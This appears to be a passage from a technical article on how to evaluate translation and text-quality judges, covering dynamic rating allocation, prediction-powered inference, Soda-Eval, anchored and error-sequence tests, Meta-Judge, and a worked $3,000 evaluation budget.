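WMT combined the new display with a change in how it distributes ratings. Giving every system the same number of ratings spends much of the budget on systems that are clearly behind. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose choosing the next system to rate while the ratings come in. Their simplest good method has four steps:

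1. People rate every system on the same five texts.
2. A program ranks the systems by their average score so far.
3. It picks a system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the system's current rank.
4. Someone rates that system's output for the next text in a fixed order, and the program updates the ranking.

With four systems, the leader gets 48% of the later ratings and the next three get 24%, 16% and 12%. This allocation is optimal if all systems' ratings are equally noisy and the importance of ranking a system correctly is inversely proportional to the square of its rank.

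The rule wastes ratings when the leader is far ahead, because it ignores the size of the gaps. Another method, confusion minimisation, estimates how likely it is that two systems are in the right order. If their average scores are a and b, their standard deviations s and t, and their numbers of ratings n and m, this probability is roughly

Φ( |a − b| / √(s²/n + t²/m) )

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. The program then chooses the system for which one more rating would most increase certainty about the ranking, giving more weight to the top places.

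If two systems are 2 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 20, the probability of ranking them correctly is about 76% after 100 ratings each and 92% after 400 each. If they were 15 points apart, the first 100 ratings each would settle the order, and further ratings would add almost nothing.

Zouhar and colleagues simulated these methods on 37 WMT campaigns from 2023 to 2025, which contained 290,000 ratings. They compared the ranking from part of the ratings with the ranking from all of them, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. The average correlation across budgets was 0.924 with equal allocation, 0.951 with the rank-based rule and 0.950 with confusion minimisation. A method that could look up the full ranking before each choice also reached 0.951, so little room for improvement remained. They didn't express the gain as a percentage of cost.

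An owner can also start with the hardest texts, which separate systems better, but plain averages then become unfair because systems with few ratings have been tested only on hard texts, while the leaders have also been tested on easier ones. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating each text's difficulty along with each system's quality. When texts were ordered by annotation time as well as difficulty, the rank-based rule reached 0.962 with this correction and 0.949 without it.

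According to the same paper, WMT used dynamic sampling for its 2026 human evaluation, which let it keep weak submissions instead of dropping them based on automatic scores. This helps a benchmark that tests evaluators, because filtering systems with one metric could favour similar metrics. WMT also planned to rank that year's evaluators by their correlation with the new contrastive ratings.

Uneven allocation leaves gaps in the data, though. An owner can rank all the systems' outputs for a text only if people have rated every one. The fixed order of texts helps, because the texts rated for a system with few ratings have also been rated for the leading systems. Annotators may also become stricter as they see a growing share of good outputs. The detailed score descriptions may reduce this drift, but the simulations reused old ratings, so they couldn't test it.

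### A few human ratings and many automatic scores

When the aim is to compare systems, automatic scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. People rate both systems' outputs on a few texts, and an automatic metric scores those texts and many others. The estimated difference between the systems is

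H + λ · (U − M)

H is the average human difference on the rated texts, M is the average metric difference on the same texts, and U is the metric difference on the unrated ones. The number λ controls how much the metric counts.

For example, suppose human judges score system A 2 points ahead on 100 texts. A's lead on the metric is 5 points on those texts but only 4 on 900 others, which suggests that the 100 texts happened to favour A. With λ = 0.5, the estimated lead is 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 5), or 1.5 points.

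For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the metric is biased, because a constant bias appears in both U and M and cancels. How much the metric helps depends on r, the correlation between the human and metric differences for a pair of systems. If there are far more unrated than rated texts, the share of human ratings saved is about r², so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% and one of 0.8 saves about 64%. With only four times as many unrated texts as rated ones, the reduction in variance is a fifth smaller.

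Gao and colleagues call the average of r² over all pairs of systems the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. They illustrate it with a hypothetical value of 0.4, which would mean about 40% fewer human ratings. Squaring WMT's segment-level figures for 2026 would probably overstate the reduction in ratings, because those figures combine different pairs of systems.

In tests that resampled ratings from six WMT datasets, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than human ratings alone, and MetricX helped much more than BLEU. Human ratings are still necessary because the 95% intervals from the GPT-based metric GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the coverage was close to 95%.

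Both systems should translate the same texts. Using separate texts for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With few rated texts, the usual significance test can also produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for such cases.

This method is less suitable for testing evaluators. If an evaluator's scores help to produce the "human" ranking, some of its random errors end up in that ranking, and its agreement with the ranking looks too high. The owner should therefore test evaluators other than the one used to reduce the number of human ratings, preferably from other model families.

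### Soda-Eval's ratings by GPT-4

A language model can also do all the rating. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) criticised dialogue benchmarks for their old chatbots and built a replacement, *SODA-EVAL*, from SODA's GPT-3.5 dialogues. They first read 100 dialogues to see what still went wrong. They found no general problem with relevance, although an earlier study of pre-2022 chatbots had found relevance faults in 48% of responses. However, 14% of the responses they read contained contradictions and 12% lacked common sense.

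GPT-4 then examined each response for the following issues, explained what it found, and gave a score from 1 to 5:

- coherence: the response contradicts or ignores something said earlier;
- commonsense: it lacks common knowledge or logic;
- assumption: it relies on information that the dialogue doesn't contain;
- repetition: it repeats earlier information;
- engagement: it lacks a behaviour or emotion that the situation calls for;
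- antisocial: it is unsafe or inappropriate;
- fluency: it contains typing or grammar errors;
- gender pronoun: a pronoun doesn't fit the usual gender of a name;
- non-textual: it includes narration, such as a description of an action;
- other: any further problem that lowers its quality.

Some categories came from recurring patterns in GPT-4's output. For example, SODA's creators had replaced many names at random without changing the pronouns, and GPT-4 repeatedly flagged the mismatches. Mendonça and colleagues put these reports in a separate category so that users could filter them out.

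The result covers 10,000 dialogues and 122,648 responses. GPT-4 found no issue in 74.6% of the responses. The most common problems were poor coherence (6.9%) and poor engagement (6.5%). The ratings cost about one cent per response, compared with an estimated 30 cents for ratings by a person paid $15 an hour.

Human annotators checked a small part of GPT-4's work. On 200 responses, they judged its issue detection correct 86% of the time on average, but agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On another 100 responses, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.73 with the average score from five people, about the same as a typical annotator's scores did (0.75).

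The correlation with GPT-4 rose to 0.82 after the annotators saw its list of issues and could revise their scores. The list may have shown them faults they had missed, but it also pulled their scores towards GPT-4's. Only the correlation from before they saw the list is independent evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people.

Small open models did poorly on the new benchmark, Soda-Eval. The best had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with GPT-4's scores, similar to GPT-3.5 Turbo's result. After training on part of Soda-Eval, Phi-3-mini reached 0.59 and Llama 3 8B reached 0.52.

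These correlations measure agreement with GPT-4, which makes the test circular. A new judge loses credit for finding a contradiction that GPT-4 missed and gains credit for repeating GPT-4's mistakes. If GPT-4 labelled 14% of responses wrongly, a perfect judge would agree with only 86% of its labels, while a copy of GPT-4 would agree with all of them.

The results show two signs of this problem. Without special training, GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the engagement problems that GPT-4 had flagged better than the open models did, and Mendonça and colleagues attribute this to the two GPT models belonging to the same family. Training also raised Phi-3-mini's correlation by 0.30 on Soda-Eval, but by only 0.04 and 0.02 on two older benchmarks with human ratings. The older benchmarks also have different responses and instructions, so imitation of GPT-4 may explain only part of the gap.

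Model ratings are therefore more useful for training a judge, or for finding texts for people to examine, than for deciding which judge is best. Soda-Eval would also need new outputs today, because all its responses come from GPT-3.5.

### Hu and colleagues' anchored ratings

Controlled damage avoids asking a model how good an existing output is. Hu and colleagues used it to build two new tests from SummEval and two from Topical-Chat, a set of rated dialogue responses. One test in each pair asks a judge to give the right rating on the original human scale. To build it for SummEval, they proceeded as follows:

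1. GPT-4o wrote new reference summaries for the original articles.
2. OpenAI's o1 inserted different numbers of errors into them. Each error concerned one part of a quality such as coherence.
3. For each rating from 1 to 5, the researchers chose five of SummEval's old summaries as anchors, favouring those on which GPT-4o and the human raters agreed.
4. GPT-4o mini compared each damaged summary with the anchors. The summary received the rating r with the highest value of

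(share of r − 1 anchors it beats) + (share of r + 1 anchors it loses to) − |wins − losses| / (number of r anchors)

The last part counts comparisons with the anchors rated r. It is zero when the new summary wins and loses equally often, as a summary at that level is expected to.

For example, a damaged summary might beat every anchor rated 1 or 2, three of the five rated 3, one of the five rated 4 and none rated 5. The value is 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4 for r = 2, 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 for r = 3, and 0.6 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.0 for r = 4, so the summary gets a 3.

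The method still depends on SummEval's old ratings, and the experts did not always agree on them. Only one of the 1,600 original summaries had a unanimous 4 for consistency, and only two had a unanimous 4 for fluency, so the experts must have disagreed on most of the five anchors for each of those scores.

### Sequences with one more error at each step

The other test measures whether a judge can detect small differences. o1 inserts errors into a good summary one at a time, so each version has one more error than the last but is otherwise unchanged. For SummEval, this gives 16 versions for each article and quality. The judge scores every version separately, and its accuracy is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the version with fewer errors gets the higher score. Equal scores count as wrong.

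These sequences need neither anchors nor a model's opinion of the finished texts. They rely only on o1 inserting a real error each time.

Both tests for SummEval cost about $326 to build and contain 12,400 texts, or less than three cents per text. Two people checked 200 examples, half from each test, and their judgements matched the intended results 84.5% of the time.

### Results for 16 judges

The table gives the averages over SummEval and Topical-Chat, with each judge's rank in brackets. The rating test uses weighted kappa, which penalises a rating more the further it is from the right one.

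| Judge | Rating test (kappa) | One-more-error test (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.789 (1) | 67.4% (5) |
| CompassJudger 32B | 0.759 (2) | 66.7% (7) |
| Themis 8B | 0.718 (3) | 41.7% (16) |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.701 (4) | 65.8% (8) |
| GPT-4o | 0.697 (5) | 69.4% (2) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.684 (6) | 68.4% (4) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.673 (7) | 68.9% (3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.645 (8) | 69.5% (1) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.634 (9) | 66.9% (6) |
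| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.627 (10) | 59.7% (11) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.606 (11) | 65.0% (9) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.599 (12) | 62.5% (10) |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.562 (13) | 59.0% (13) |
| CritiqueLLM 6B | 0.415 (14) | 59.6% (12) |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.322 (15) | 48.4% (15) |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.207 (16) | 51.4% (14) |

Themis 8B, a model trained specifically to evaluate text, fell from third place to last. Its accuracy of 41.7% is worse than guessing, but this may be because it often gave neighbouring versions the same score, which gets no credit, rather than because it scored the damaged versions higher. Themis may therefore be good at sorting texts into broad levels but unable to separate texts within a level.

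The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.51, but this rises to 0.77 without Themis. The other judges therefore rank fairly similarly on the two tests, although the order at the top still changes. Hu and colleagues suggest using the rating test to choose a judge for filtering training data, and the one-more-error test to choose a judge for comparing similar outputs.

They also asked the judges to compare neighbouring versions directly. This worked worse for the general models, with GPT-4o's accuracy on the SummEval sequences falling from 66.9% to 40.1%. Prometheus 2 8x7B, a model trained for evaluation, improved from 57.5% to 69.4%. Direct comparison became competitive for general models only when the versions differed by several errors. An owner should therefore test a judge in the format people will use.

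These judges are all old now, so their ranking doesn't help in choosing one today. The finding that a single overall score can hide a large weakness still applies.

### Six damage levels in Meta-Judge

Researchers can directly test whether damaged texts can replace human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had three open models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (0) to severe false statements (5). They ranked metrics by how closely each metric's scores followed the damage levels, then compared this ranking with one based on human ratings of real outputs. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations they report between the two rankings for the three models, with and without examples in the prompt.

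| Task and dataset | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Question answering, Slovak | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Question answering, Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Question answering, English (MOCHA) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| News summarisation (RoSE) | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

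The high figures for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation are partly an artefact. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it fails completely on Ukrainian and is easy to identify as a bad metric. For English-to-Czech, where all the systems were strong, the damage levels were a much poorer guide to which metrics agree with human judgements.

In summarisation, results depend heavily on which model is used to damage the texts. With examples in the prompt, Qwen 3 30B reached 0.83 and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.04. Changing the wording of the prompt had little effect in a test on Czech question answering. A benchmark owner needs some human ratings to tell which model will work best on a new task.

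Even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't show that the method can choose between current LLM judges. Eigler and colleagues ranked different settings of seven metrics, including BLEU, chrF and COMET, but no LLM judges. Separating poor word-overlap metrics from good learned ones is easier than separating several strong judges.

### Whether injected errors resemble real ones

Inserted errors have the advantage that the owner knows where they are. But the owner or a model chose them, so they can't reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought of. Three differences from real outputs are especially important.

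The damaged texts can contain far more errors than a current model's summary, which is more likely to have one or two. Hu and colleagues prompted for summaries of three or four sentences, yet their longest sequences add around 15 errors. They found that judges distinguished neighbouring versions better when the texts still had few errors, so the average over the whole sequence may underestimate how well a judge handles realistic summaries.

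A single inserted error is also usually local, such as a wrong name or an unclear sentence. Current models may write accurate sentences but choose the wrong information from a long source. In the 2026 comparison described earlier, human summaries were more informative than model summaries, as well as more faithful. A test that only changes names and numbers would miss the difference in informativeness.

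Finally, every version in a sequence has nearly the same style and length. This isolates error detection well, but it also means the sequences can't measure a judge's bias towards longer answers or its own model family's style. Real systems differ in both style and length, so a judge with such a bias could score perfectly on the sequences and still rank real systems wrongly.

If the undamaged text serves as the reference, a reference-based metric can score well by counting changed words, whether or not the changes are errors. Eigler and colleagues' lowest level, a paraphrase, partly prevents this because it changes many words without harming the text.

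An owner can make the damage more realistic by first marking the errors in about 100 current outputs. The marked errors show which kinds to insert, how often, and how many to put in one text. The owner can then mix damaged texts with real outputs and ask people to pick out the damaged ones. If people usually can, a judge may be able to as well.

### New summaries of old articles

Hu and colleagues say their method avoids potential contamination, but they keep SummEval's original articles. The tested judges were trained before the new summaries existed, so they could not have memorised the summaries or their ratings, which would be the most serious contamination for a judge.

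The articles and their original reference summaries are still old and public. A judge that has memorized an article's facts may detect an inserted error more easily than it would in a new article. Nobody has measured this advantage in these tests. It is probably smaller than the advantage of having memorized the ratings, but it could vary between judges.

The protection is also temporary, because Hu and colleagues planned to release their data and later models could train on it. This is easy to solve because the cost is low enough for an owner to build a private version from recent articles every year. The anchors don't prevent this, since the method already compares summaries of different articles.

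### Choosing a route with $3,000

Suppose a benchmark owner has $3,000 to test several LLM judges on summaries by six current systems. People rate three summaries of an article side by side, at an assumed cost of $2 per summary. The table uses an assumed cost of three cents per model rating and Hu and colleagues' average cost for damaged texts.

| Route | What $3,000 would buy | Where the right answer comes from |
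|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 1,500 ratings | People's judgement of real outputs |
| Model ratings | 100,000 ratings | Another model's judgement |
| Controlled damage | About 115,000 texts | The number or severity of inserted errors |

The cheap routes provide far more texts than the owner needs, so buying more of them wouldn't help. The money should go mainly to human ratings, because only these show how the judges handle real differences between the six systems. A sensible plan would be:

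1. Spend $150 on short sequences with zero to three errors, including a human check of a sample. Drop judges that can't order them.
2. Spend $600 on rating all six systems on 50 recent articles.
3. If three systems are clearly behind, spend $1,500 on rating the other three on 250 more articles.
4. Spend $600 on second ratings of 300 summaries by different people.
5. Keep $150 for generating the summaries and running the judges.

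Steps 2 and 3 give each leading system ratings on 300 articles. If the difference between two systems' ratings on a five-point scale has a standard deviation of one point across articles, the 95% margin for their average difference is ±0.11 points. Spreading the same 1,050 ratings equally over six systems would cover 175 articles and give a margin of ±0.15. The first design could therefore detect a real gap of 0.13 points that the second might miss.

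The 250 later articles provide 750 pairs of summaries by leading systems. The owner can test the judges on these pairs without reusing the ratings that selected the leaders. If people prefer one summary in each pair and a judge agrees with them 60% of the time, the margin of error is about ±3.5 points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same article are related. The 750 pairs are enough to distinguish a judge with 60% agreement from one with 70%, but probably not from one with 62%.

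The second ratings in step 4 show how much agreement to expect. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement for metrics (0.78 to 0.83) than for annotators (0.96) in chemistry, a field new to the metrics. Without the annotators' figure for comparison, the metrics' agreement might look satisfactory.

If the aim were to compare the six systems rather than the judges, the owner could add automatic scores on thousands of further articles. If the differences between systems in human ratings and in automatic scores had a correlation of 0.5, 300 human-rated articles would give about the same precision as 400 without the automatic scores. If the aim were to train a judge, the owner might spend most of the money on model ratings and keep the human ratings for testing.

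With only $300, the owner could buy 150 human ratings, enough for three systems on 50 articles. That is too few to tell similar judges apart, but enough to spot a judge that does well on damaged texts and badly on real summaries. The owner would therefore have to choose a judge mainly by its results on the damaged texts, and should report the result as a test of error detection rather than of agreement with people.
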